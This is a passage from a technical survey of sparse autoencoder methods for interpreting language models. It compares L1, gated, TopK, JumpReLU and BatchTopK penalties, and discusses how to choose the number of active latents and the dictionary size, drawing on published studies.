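At λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 is reconstructed as 0.9, and the latent stays off for any strength below 0.1. This effect is called shrinkage, and it can be worse when directions overlap. If two features of the triangle (three directions 120 degrees apart) are both active at 1, each is reconstructed as 1 − λ, or 0.8. Their directions partly cancel, so lowering both values adds less reconstruction error than it would if the directions were perpendicular.

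Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that Tibshirani described shrinkage in 1996 for linear regression with an L1 penalty, and that Wright and Sharkey pointed it out for sparse autoencoders in 2024.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect by calculating how much rescaling an autoencoder's reconstructions would minimise the error. Reconstructions from L1 autoencoders were consistently too small, and the bias grew with λ. Raising λ to get fewer active latents therefore also makes the values of the latents that remain active less accurate.

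Training can lower an L1 penalty just by scaling down the feature values and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each direction. Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic later made this unnecessary by using the penalty Σ f_i ‖d_i‖, which weights each value by the length of its direction. This penalty still causes shrinkage.

A penalty that levels off for large values should cause less shrinkage. In a 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues discuss such a penalty, based on the tanh function, which rises steeply near zero and then flattens. A strongly active latent is then penalized little more than a moderately active one, much as it would be under L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite this note when they warn that measures of sparsity and reconstruction do not fully capture an autoencoder's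 quality.

### Gated autoencoders: separating detection from measurement

Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, observe that the encoder has two jobs. It detects which features are active, which requires some pressure towards sparsity, and it estimates how strong they are, where the same pressure causes bias. Their gated sparse autoencoder does these jobs separately:

g = W_gate(h − b_d) + b_gate

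f = 1[g > 0] · ReLU(W_mag(h − b_d) + b_mag)

The factor 1[g > 0] is 1 for each latent whose gate value is positive and 0 for the rest. To save parameters, the two matrices share the same directions and differ only in one scaling factor per latent. The training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ ReLU(g_i) + ‖h − ĥ_gate‖²

Here ĥ is the ordinary reconstruction, and ĥ_gate is the reconstruction the decoder would produce from ReLU(g). The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. The last term is necessary because a step function passes no gradient back, so without this term the gate would only learn to close. Training doesn't adjust the decoder to lower the last term, which keeps the penalty from influencing the dictionary directly.

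For a single feature of strength a, minimising the sum of the penalty and the last term gives a gate value of a − λ/2, the same shrunken value as before. But the gate value now determines only whether the latent is active. At λ = 0.2, the latent is active for strengths above 0.1, and a strength of 1 is reconstructed as 1.

The team compared gated and L1 autoencoders on three language models, the largest of which was Gemma-7B. Because a gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more computation to train, they gave the L1 autoencoders 50% more latents. They then plotted reconstruction quality against L0 for autoencoders trained at different values of λ. Researchers use these curves to compare penalties because any penalty can give a better reconstruction if it allows more active latents. The gated autoencoders had better curves at every site tested, and at many sites they needed about half as many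 active latents for the same quality. Their reconstructions also showed almost no shrinkage.

Removing shrinkage accounts for little of this gain. The researchers took a trained L1 autoencoder, froze its directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This corrected the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated autoencoder, so most of the improvement seems to come from better encoder and decoder directions. The directions matter more to superposition theory than shrinkage does, because they are supposed to be the network's features and rescaling cannot correct a wrong direction.

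Part of the gap may simply reflect the many weakly active latents that L1 autoencoders tend to have. These latents raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction, and the team acknowledges that deleting them after training might be an easy way to close some of the gap.

Researchers switched from L1 to gating because L1 has a known statistical defect, shrinkage of feature activations, and because gating reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues present the superposition hypothesis as the original motivation for sparse autoencoders, but add that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if it were false.

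### TopK: fixing the number of active latents

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty altogether. Their encoder is

f = TopK(W_e(h − b_d))

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. The loss, apart from a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing, is just the squared error. The method is older than superposition theory, since Makhzani and Frey introduced k-sparse autoencoders in 2013.

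Gao and colleagues give four reasons for the change, none of which depends on how features are distributed. It eliminates the L1 penalty and the shrinkage it causes. It lets the researcher choose L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. It gives a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity than L1. It also removes weak activations, which tend to be harder to interpret, as they were for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent.

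To check for shrinkage, the team kept the set of active latents fixed on each input and searched for the non-negative values that gave the best reconstruction. For L1 autoencoders, these values were larger on average than the encoder's, as the formula f = a − λ/2 predicts. TopK autoencoders showed no such tendency, and their corrections were smaller. Even with the best values, the L1 autoencoders did not match TopK. This agrees with the result from gated autoencoders that a better penalty improves more than just the latents' values.

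However, TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, whereas the number of active features varies in the toy model. With 4,096 independent features, each active with probability 0.01, an average of 41 are active. The standard deviation is √(4,096 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 6, so the number falls between 28 and 54 on roughly 95% of inputs. An autoencoder with k = 41 would have the right number on only about 6% of inputs and be off by five on average. When fewer than 41 features are active, it has to activate latents for absent features, and when more than 41 are active, it has to leave some out.

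An average error of five out of 41 is not large. The error is proportionally larger when fewer features are active, because the standard deviation shrinks more slowly than the average. At p = 0.001, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. Gao and colleagues say that a fixed k is probably not the best choice and that constraining the average would be better.

They also found that autoencoders adapt to the value of k they train with. When they allowed more than k latents at test time, reconstruction improved slightly at first and then got much worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss with 4k active latents during training fixed this, but made reconstruction slightly worse at k itself. Without such a fix, a trained TopK autoencoder can't simply use more latents on inputs that contain more features.

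### JumpReLU: an L0 penalty with gradients

The DeepMind team's next design comes closest to the penalty that the toy model implies. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replace the ReLU with a function that has a separate threshold θ_i for each latent:

JumpReLU(z_i) = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

They train it with a loss that penalises the number of active latents directly:

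‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The JumpReLU autoencoder's main change was its loss, since the gated autoencoder still relied on L1 to train its gate. The activation function changed little, because a gated autoencoder whose two matrices share their directions is mathematically equivalent to one with JumpReLU.

For a single feature without interference, the three penalties give the following values. The L1 and gated columns use λ = 0.2, and the L0 column uses the penalty of 0.092 from the earlier example.

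| True strength | L1 | Gated | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount for each active feature, whatever its value. For features that do not interfere, the best solution is therefore to return strong values in full and set weak ones to zero, which an activation function with a jump can do.

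The difficulty is training the thresholds. On a single input, a tiny change in θ_i almost never switches a latent on or off, so the gradient is zero. Over many inputs, however, the average loss does change smoothly. Raising θ_i slightly switches the latent off on the few inputs where its value was just above the threshold. This increases the average reconstruction error and reduces the average number of active latents. The slope of the average loss is

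(average increase in error when a latent at its threshold switches off − λ) × (density of z_i at θ_i)

Training estimates this slope from the inputs whose z_i lies within a narrow window around the threshold. Such a substitute for a missing gradient is called a straight-through estimator. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few inputs fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. The threshold settles where switching on a barely active latent reduces the error by λ on average. The toy model gives the same rule, but with λ replaced by 2σ² log((1 − p_i)/p_i), which differs between latents.

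JumpReLU autoencoders also use a different number of latents on each input, as the toy model requires, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not derive their penalty from assumptions about features. They say they aimed to avoid the faults of L1 and to reconstruct activations more faithfully at a given sparsity. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in each of three layers. JumpReLU consistently beat gated autoencoders and matched or slightly beat TopK. The team calls this a "mild improvement" over existing methods.

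JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did, and these latents tended to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. But 80 such latents would account for eight or more of the active latents on a typical token, which total fewer than 100.

The toy model's penalty would probably not fix this. At p = 0.1 the logarithm is 2.2, less than half its value at p = 0.01, so the penalty would weigh less on frequent latents relative to rare ones. A researcher who wants to discourage very frequent latents needs a reason from outside the calculation, such as the view that real features are rarely that common.

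### BatchTopK and current practice

TopK sets L0 directly, and JumpReLU allows the number of active latents to vary between inputs. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) combine the two in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. For a batch of B activation vectors, they keep the B × k largest latent values in the whole batch. The average number of active latents per input is then exactly k, but some inputs can have more than others. After training, they replace this selection with a JumpReLU activation that has the same threshold for every latent, so that the result for one input no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

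Their objection to a fixed k is close to the theory, because it concerns the assumption that every activation vector contains the same number of units. In their experiments, which set the average number of active latents at 16, 32 or 64, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. If the latents fired independently, the standard deviation of this number would be at most the square root of the average, which is 4, 5.7 or 8, so the observed range is too wide for any of the three settings. The inputs with one active latent are mainly the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. Still, the result suggests that the number of active features varies more across real inputs than it would if features were independent, which makes a fixed k a worse approximation than it is in the toy model.

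On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU and generally better than TopK, and it did less damage to the language model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B it also reconstructed best, but JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions better unless the average number of active latents per token was as low as 16. The two studies that include JumpReLU used different models, dictionary sizes and amounts of training data (eight billion tokens for the DeepMind study and one billion for Bussmann and colleagues), and in each the researchers' own method came out at or near the top. Shi and colleagues find a similar problem with comparisons between gated and TopK autoencoders, where the ranking depends on how researchers match dictionary sizes, measure fidelity and deal with dead latents. The advantage over plain L1 is better supported than any ranking among the newer methods, since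 Rajamanoharan and colleagues found it for gated autoencoders and Gao and colleagues for TopK.

In its January 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic described a set of techniques for training dictionaries, including a new way to train JumpReLU, and asked readers to treat them as preliminary results. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* says that Anthropic published the method without sample code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification, and that other researchers largely ignored it. The post recommends the method and reports that SAELens, a widely used software library, now supports it. It also says that most practitioners use BatchTopK because it is much easier to train.

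Both designs are still widely used. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. Matryoshka autoencoders, a 2025 design that trains nested dictionaries, use BatchTopK. Researchers seem to have weighed convenience about as heavily as the curves when choosing between them.

### Better curves and interpretability

Researchers adopted the newer penalties largely because they gave better reconstruction-sparsity curves. If those curves measured how well an autoencoder recovers the network's features, we would expect better curves to come with latents that are noticeably easier to interpret, but the evidence that they do is weak.

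Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked 12 raters whether individual latents were interpretable, without telling them whether each latent came from a gated autoencoder. Raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", scored as 2, 1 and 0. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), which was just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.060). Gated latents are quite possibly a little more interpretable, but this gain is modest compared with halving the number of active latents.

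The JumpReLU study collected 405 ratings from five raters and found gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents about equally interpretable. The study also had a language model explain 1,000 latents from each autoencoder and predict their activity from the explanations. JumpReLU scored slightly higher than gated on average, but scores varied far more among latents of the same design than between designs. Bussmann and colleagues did not test their design's interpretability but expected it to resemble TopK's because the two designs are so similar.

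The clearest gain comes from Gao and colleagues' comparison of TopK with L1. They generated simple token-pattern explanations and checked them against the latents' activity. The explanations for TopK latents covered more than one and a half times as large a share of each latent's activations as those for L1 latents, and their predictions were correct only slightly less often. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer stray activations. The method can describe only very simple patterns, so it provides little evidence about latents that respond to meaning or context.

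The curves are also limited in principle. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with one active latent, by having a direction for every possible vector. Such a dictionary would have the best possible curve but reveal nothing about the network.

An L0 penalty with the same λ for every latent can be lower for an incorrect dictionary than for the correct one. Suppose two independent features are either on or off, each is on for 10% of inputs, and their directions are perpendicular. The correct dictionary has two latents and reconstructs every input exactly with an average L0 of 0.2. If we add a third latent for the two features together, reconstruction is still exact, but one latent replaces two on the 1% of inputs where both features are on, so the average L0 falls to 0.19. The larger dictionary therefore has the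 lower penalty, even though its third latent represents a combination that is not a feature.

The toy model's own penalty does not have this flaw. To compare dictionaries, we have to keep the terms that were constant when the dictionary was fixed, so each active latent adds −log p_i to the penalty and each inactive one adds −log(1 − p_i), where p_i is how often that latent fires. The average penalty is 0.650 for the correct dictionary and 0.661 for the one with the extra latent. The combination occurs so rarely that a separate latent for it adds more to the penalty than it removes. Taking frequency into account can help to find the right dictionary, and all the penalties described here leave it out.

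Better reconstruction-sparsity curves are still useful to anyone inserting reconstructions into a running model, where accuracy matters directly. But as Shi and colleagues stress, they do not show that the learned dictionary is the one that generated the data.

The theory narrows the choice of penalty but does not settle it. It requires training to favour few active latents, which rules out training a large dictionary on squared error alone. It supports L1 only as a substitute for L0, and an L0 penalty follows only if we add assumptions about noise, independence and the strength of active features. TopK's fixed number of active latents conflicts with the toy model, but not with the premise that few features are active at once.

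## Setting how many latents are active

Whichever penalty a researcher picks, its strength still has to be set, through λ in a JumpReLU autoencoder or k in a TopK one. Either number fixes the average L0. If the theory's premises hold, there is a correct value for it. When feature i is active with probability p_i, the average number of active features is

L0* = Σ p_i

The average number of features active on an input is the sum of each feature's probability of being active. Correlations between features change how much the number varies from input to input, but not its average. For a trained network this sum is unknown, and the theory's premises require only that it be small.

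Researchers have mostly treated L0 as a setting they can choose freely to trade reconstruction against sparsity. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that a sparse autoencoder learns the wrong latents if L0 is set incorrectly.

### Too few active latents

Their smallest test has five features with perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is positively correlated (0.4) with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. The researchers trained BatchTopK autoencoders, whose average L0 need not be a whole number.

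At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions. At an L0 of 1.8, training started from the correct dictionary, so a bad starting point could not explain any departure from it. The latents for features 1 to 4 each still gained a positive component of feature 0. With negative correlations the component was negative, and without correlation the latents did not mix features. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

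Five features fit into 20 dimensions without superposition, so interference cannot be the cause in this test. Adding small overlaps between the directions did not remove the pattern. The negative mixtures are more worrying for language, because most topics exclude each other. In the researchers' example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

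A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder's L0 was also set to 11, it again found every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, while at 18 some latents were wrong but many were still correct.

### Why the wrong dictionary has the lower error

At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder with the true directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Training to reduce the error therefore moved the autoencoder away from the true directions.

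Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with two perpendicular features, each of strength 1 when active. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The autoencoder can activate only one latent at a time. With the correct directions, it reconstructs feature 1 exactly when it is alone but misses feature 2 whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.4 across all inputs. If the first latent points along (0.6, 0.4) instead, the error is 0.31 when feature 1 is alone and 0.08 when both are present, and the average across all inputs falls to 0.15.

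The example keeps the second latent fixed on feature 2. If this latent could move too, it would point along (1, 1), and the autoencoder would reconstruct every input exactly, with one latent for "feature 1 alone" and another for "both".

The researchers also prove a general result for TopK autoencoders with tied weights and no offsets. If some inputs contain more than k features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, because tilting latent i by a small amount ε towards feature j can reduce the error. On inputs where latent i fires and feature j is active but excluded from the top k, the tilt restores a little of feature j and lowers the squared error by about 2ε m_i m_j, where m_i and m_j are the strengths of features i and j. On all other inputs, it raises the error by an amount of order ε² at most, so the reduction is larger than the increase when ε is small enough.

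This theorem applies more widely than the paper suggests. If features are independent, roughly half of all inputs contain more than k of them even when k equals the true average, so training with plain TopK always somewhat favors latents that mix features. BatchTopK largely avoids this because its k is only an average across the batch, so a single input can activate more than k latents.

The theorem also matches the experiments only partly. Because strengths are positive, it predicts a positive mixture for any two features that compete in this way, whatever their correlation. But the trained autoencoders showed no mixing when features were uncorrelated and negative mixing when they were negatively correlated. The likely reason is that the theorem leaves out the learned offset. An offset can supply the average of whatever the latents miss, which leaves the latents to capture only departures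 from that average, and these depend on the correlations.

### Too many active latents

When L0 is too high, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the data as well as the right one, so the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them. For example, if there are again two perpendicular features, non-negative amounts of latents along (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) can reproduce any non-negative combination of the features exactly. But both latents have to be active even when only one feature is, so only a tight limit on L0 would rule this dictionary out.

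An L0 that is too low seems harder to correct during training than one that is too high. In one run, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11, and the autoencoder ended with the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Training with a low L0 seems to lead to a poor solution that is hard to leave.

A high L0 has drawbacks, though. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares two TopK autoencoders trained on a toy model, one with k = 4 and a deliberately degraded one with k = 13. The share of latents that counted as correct recoveries was 1.00 with k = 4 and 0.11 with k = 13. The study then matched each of 22 features to a latent and switched that latent off. With k = 13, this changed nothing for 17 of the features, because the matched latent was already inactive when the feature was present. One of these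 latents had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its feature, above the usual 0.90 threshold for a successful recovery.

### Estimating L0 for a language model

In a language model there are no true features to compare with, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs only the dictionary. It is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = average of |d_i · d_j| over all pairs i < j

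If two latents for perpendicular features both contain some of a third feature, in amounts γ_i and γ_j, their cosine similarity is γ_i γ_j instead of zero. Widespread mixing therefore raises c_dec. In the 50-feature test, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it was still lowest near that value when the features were represented in only 40 dimensions.

With only 25 latents for the 50 features, c_dec was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the sum of the activation probabilities of the 25 most common features. So the correct L0 increases with dictionary size.

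The researchers then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0, and measured sparse probing performance on more than 100 tasks. For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, c_dec rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise came at an L0 of around 200, and sparse probing results were also best there. In layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

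The agreement between two quite different measures is decent evidence that very low values do damage, but weaker evidence for 200 in particular. The researchers recommend c_dec more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. The measure also relies on the assumption that the true directions are nearly perpendicular. A network may well give related features similar directions, and the correct dictionary would then not have the lowest c_dec. The formula used earlier for a layer of 512 dimensions also puts 200 close to the limit of what L1 minimisation could recover if Gemma's 2,304 dimensions held 32,768 features in random directions.

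There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, most of Gemma's latents looked cleaner than at 200, but others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others, since nothing requires all latents to have the same threshold. This would also explain why JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high.

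In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also tested a range of L0 values on much larger artificial data, with 16,384 correlated features and a true L0 of 34. An L0 of about 25 worked best for most autoencoder designs. One would expect a value below 34, because the autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. But the optimum was a compromise, because raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when those features were absent. No independent team appears to have repeated the test on language models.

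Other ways of estimating L0 also have problems. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed choosing the setting that gives the shortest description of the data. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, this method cannot select an L0 for a given dictionary size, because it only compares autoencoders that reconstruct about equally well. Lee and colleagues add latents on each input until their combined length is close to that of the activation vector, which tends to give a far higher L0 than most researchers consider practical. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried minimising c_dec automatically during training, which worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

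Two other designs vary the number of active latents by input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) sets it from a linear probe's estimate of how complex the text is, and *SoftSAE* (2026) learns it during training. Neither shows that the resulting average number of active latents is correct. In *AdaptiveK*, the researcher also still has to choose the minimum and maximum.

### What this does to reconstruction-sparsity curves

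Sparse autoencoders are usually ranked by how well they reconstruct their inputs at a given L0, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues based their case for JumpReLU on this comparison. To test it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took the autoencoder with the true directions, varied only how many latents it could use, and compared its reconstruction with that of trained autoencoders. The trained ones reconstructed better at every L0 below 11, so a training method that found exactly the right features would rank below them in that range.

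The objection applies only below the true L0, but most comparisons may be made there. Bussmann and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2 2B, for instance, went no higher than an average of 64 active latents. If the correct value is anywhere near 200, mixing features improves the score at every setting they tested. In that case, the newer designs' better curves at these settings are not evidence of a more accurate dictionary, though this doesn't show that the designs are worse than the L1 autoencoders they replaced.

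The curves can also mislead because an autoencoder can reconstruct well without recovering the features well. In *SynthSAEBench*, matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed best but recovered features poorly, while Matryoshka autoencoders did the reverse. Packing the features into fewer dimensions made matching pursuit explain more of the variance but recover the features less well, so it was apparently using the overlaps between directions to fit the data.

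### How practitioners set L0

Most researchers train at several values of k and pick a compromise. *AudioSAE* (2026), on speech and audio models, tried k from 25 to 200 and chose 50 as the best balance of reconstruction, sparsity and compression. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) tried 8, 16 and 32 and chose 16. *ScopeSAE* (2026) scales k with the width of the language model. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a heuristic choice of a sparsity that "aligns with human expectations".

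The best number of active latents can also depend on what the autoencoder is used for. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026), fewer active latents generally gave more accurate estimates of a causal effect, but with more active latents the confidence intervals contained the true effect more often. The paper calls for better guidance on setting k.

Large public releases mostly stay at or below 100. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an average L0 close to 100 for the "canonical" Gemma Scope autoencoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual L0 penalty with one that grows with the squared distance from a target. Its targets are 10 and 100 for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, and 10, 50 and 150 for four selected layers. Google's model card, *gemma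 scope 2 4b it*, recommends the "medium" setting of 30 to 60 for most tasks. Actual values can differ a little from the targets. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured 57 to 62 for medium autoencoders on Gemma-3-1B, and 20 to 24 for small ones, whose stated range is 10 to 20. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, includes an autoencoder whose name gives its L0 as 100.

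Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the autoencoders on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, had an L0 below 100. They conclude that most autoencoders in use have too low an L0. Their sweeps support this for Gemma-2-2B, but it is an extrapolation for other models, since the correct L0 depends on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. Some uses may not be sensitive to L0. For example, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) studied descriptions of latents at an L0 of 10 to 20, and its main finding held when L0 changed.

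### A procedure for choosing L0

The evidence supports a procedure along these lines:

1. Fix the dictionary size first, because the correct L0 depends on it.
2. Use a design that lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, and train at values well above the usual range. For a model like Gemma-2-2B, that means from about 20 to at least 500.
3. Plot c_dec against L0 and discard everything below the bend where it starts to rise steeply.
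4. Choose among the remaining values by a test with known labels, such as sparse probing. Where no labels exist, as for many models of biological or chemical data, take the value at the bend.
5. If L0 has to change during training, start high and lower it.

A steep rise in c_dec together with poor probing results suggests that L0 is too low. An L0 that is too high is harder to detect because c_dec can stay flat well above the bend, especially with JumpReLU. Another check is to project ordinary activation vectors onto the decoder directions. Most latents should have little relation to any given input, so most projections should be close to zero. In Gemma, the projections spread widely at L0 values of 10 and 2,000, but much less at 200.

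The theory's premises imply that L0, the average number of latents active per input, should be small and should match how often the features in the dictionary occur. They do not determine its exact value, and reconstruction error is not a reliable way to find one.

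## Setting the dictionary size

The correct L0 depends on the number of latents in the dictionary, so a researcher has to choose the dictionary size first. According to superposition theory, the ideal dictionary has one latent for each feature the network represents, but nobody knows how many features a trained language model has. Cunningham and colleagues treated the ratio of dictionary size to vector length as an adjustable setting from the start. Their stated goal was for every feature to have a latent close to it, which a dictionary that is far too large could also achieve.

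### How little the capacity relation fixes

The theory does set limits. Superposition means more features than dimensions, so a dictionary for a layer of 512 dimensions needs more than 512 latents. Compressed sensing gives an upper limit: a decoder can recover n features, each active with probability p, only if m is at least some constant times np ln(1/p). Setting the unknown constant to 1 gives these ceilings for m = 512:

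| Each feature is active on | Most features a decoder could recover |
|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | about 11,000 |
| 1 input in 1,000 | about 74,000 |
| 1 input in a million | about 37 million |

The figures also depend on the constant. With the formula for random directions used earlier, the first two fall to about 4,900 and 34,000. Rarity has a much larger effect, but nobody has measured it for real features. The figures are also only upper bounds, and a trained network may fall well below them. So for a layer of this width, the theory allows anything from 513 latents to many millions.

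### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. The latents kept becoming more specific as the dictionaries grew, which the team called feature splitting. If the layer had 5,000 features, one might instead expect dictionaries to improve up to about that size and then leave the extra latents unused.

With 512 latents, a single latent responded to base64 text. With 4,096, three did. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third made no sense until the researchers noticed that its examples decoded to ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more. The network needs to distinguish letters from digits to predict the next token. The tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit cannot follow a token that ends in a digit, and the digit latent raises the probability of a digit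 coming next much less than the letter latent does.

Other splits look less like discoveries, such as the hundreds of latents the team found for the word "the", including separate ones for its use in physics and in mathematics. The team had not expected this and considered two explanations. The L1 penalty may push training towards a separate latent for each combination of word and topic, because one active latent is sparser than two. Or the network itself may store the combinations, because this lets it make sharper predictions than adding the effects of "the" and "physics" would.

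Bricken and colleagues believe the second explanation holds to some extent. They point out that finer latents have more specific effects. For example, the latent for "the" in machine learning text makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. This evidence is inconclusive because effects on the output scores roughly add up in a one-layer model, so a direction that was merely the sum of "the" and "machine learning" would favour the same words.

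They conclude that on some versions of the theory, finding the "correct number of features" may not be "well-posed".

### Colours and shapes

A small example shows how the penalty can produce such combinations by itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) takes it from an essay by Lewis Smith. Every input is a red, green or blue circle, square or triangle. Suppose the network has six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. Their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and an active feature always has strength 1. The activation vector for a blue square is then the blue direction plus the square direction.

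A dictionary with the six true directions reconstructs every input exactly. Two latents are active at 1 each, so L0 is 2 and the total activity that L1 penalises is also 2. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, also reconstructs every input exactly, but with only one latent active, so L0 is 1. The vector for a blue square has length √2, so the blue-square latent reconstructs it with a total activity of 1.41. Either penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, which contains none of the network's six features.

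Setting L0 correctly does not solve the problem. A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 can reach zero error with either dictionary, so minimizing its loss need not recover the true one.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the same thing happens in general with an L1 penalty. If two latents are active on an input, a single latent pointing in the direction of their sum could replace them with less total activity, just as one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. Adding latents can therefore keep lowering the loss until every distinct direction in the data, measured from the learned offset, has its own latent. In the example this happens at nine latents, and a tenth does not lower the loss further. Real activation vectors rarely share an exact direction, so for them the limit is close to one latent per data point. The strength of the penalty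 also affects the count, because vectors within a distance λ of the offset need no latent.

Dorrell also derives conditions that the latents of any optimal dictionary must meet. A "labrador" latent that fires only when a "dog" latent fires violates them, unless both have the same direction. Replacing "dog" with a separate latent for each breed removes the violation. So a large dictionary may lack a general dog latent even if the network has a general dog feature. In a trained autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, all 14 million pairs of latents that Dorrell checked met the conditions, which suggests that the analysis applies to real autoencoders even though it assumes an ideal encoder.

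Conjecture still recovered its artificial features with up to eight times as many latents as features, probably because the features varied in strength. Two features of varying strength together produce a range of directions, so a single combined latent can't replace them as it does for a blue square.

### Scaling laws

In 2024, laboratories trained much larger dictionaries and measured how reconstruction improved with size. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the squared error, measured relative to always predicting the average activation vector. For 32 active latents, their formula works out at about

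error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where n is the number of latents. Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the first term by about 11%. The formula gives 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16 million, the size of their largest autoencoder. The constant 0.20 is error that no number of latents removes at this sparsity. The team suggests that it may come from noise or from structure of another kind.

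The error falls smoothly, with no bend where the features run out, so this curve doesn't indicate a right size. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain how superposition theory could produce such a curve. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and each new latent captures the most common feature still missing. The features left out after n latents then have a combined frequency proportional to n^(−α), and the error falls as the same power of n. The theory is therefore consistent with the missing bend, but only if the tail of rare features is too long for the experiment to reach its end.

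*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by a team at Anthropic led by Adly Templeton, reports results that fit this account. According to Michaud and colleagues, the team found that autoencoders learn latents for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occur. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the team's largest dictionary were ever active.

Larger dictionaries also scored better on most of Gao and colleagues' other measures, including how well the best latent predicted known properties such as sentiment. But when the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent autoencoder's reconstructions, the model performed like one trained with a tenth of the computation. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The researchers warn against choosing a size by reconstruction error alone, since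 a larger dictionary can reach a low error more easily because it has more ways to describe each input.

### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Feature splitting and the scaling laws leave it unclear whether the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent something new or divide up what a smaller dictionary already had. Leask and colleagues investigated this with eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions.

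| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Share of the model's performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

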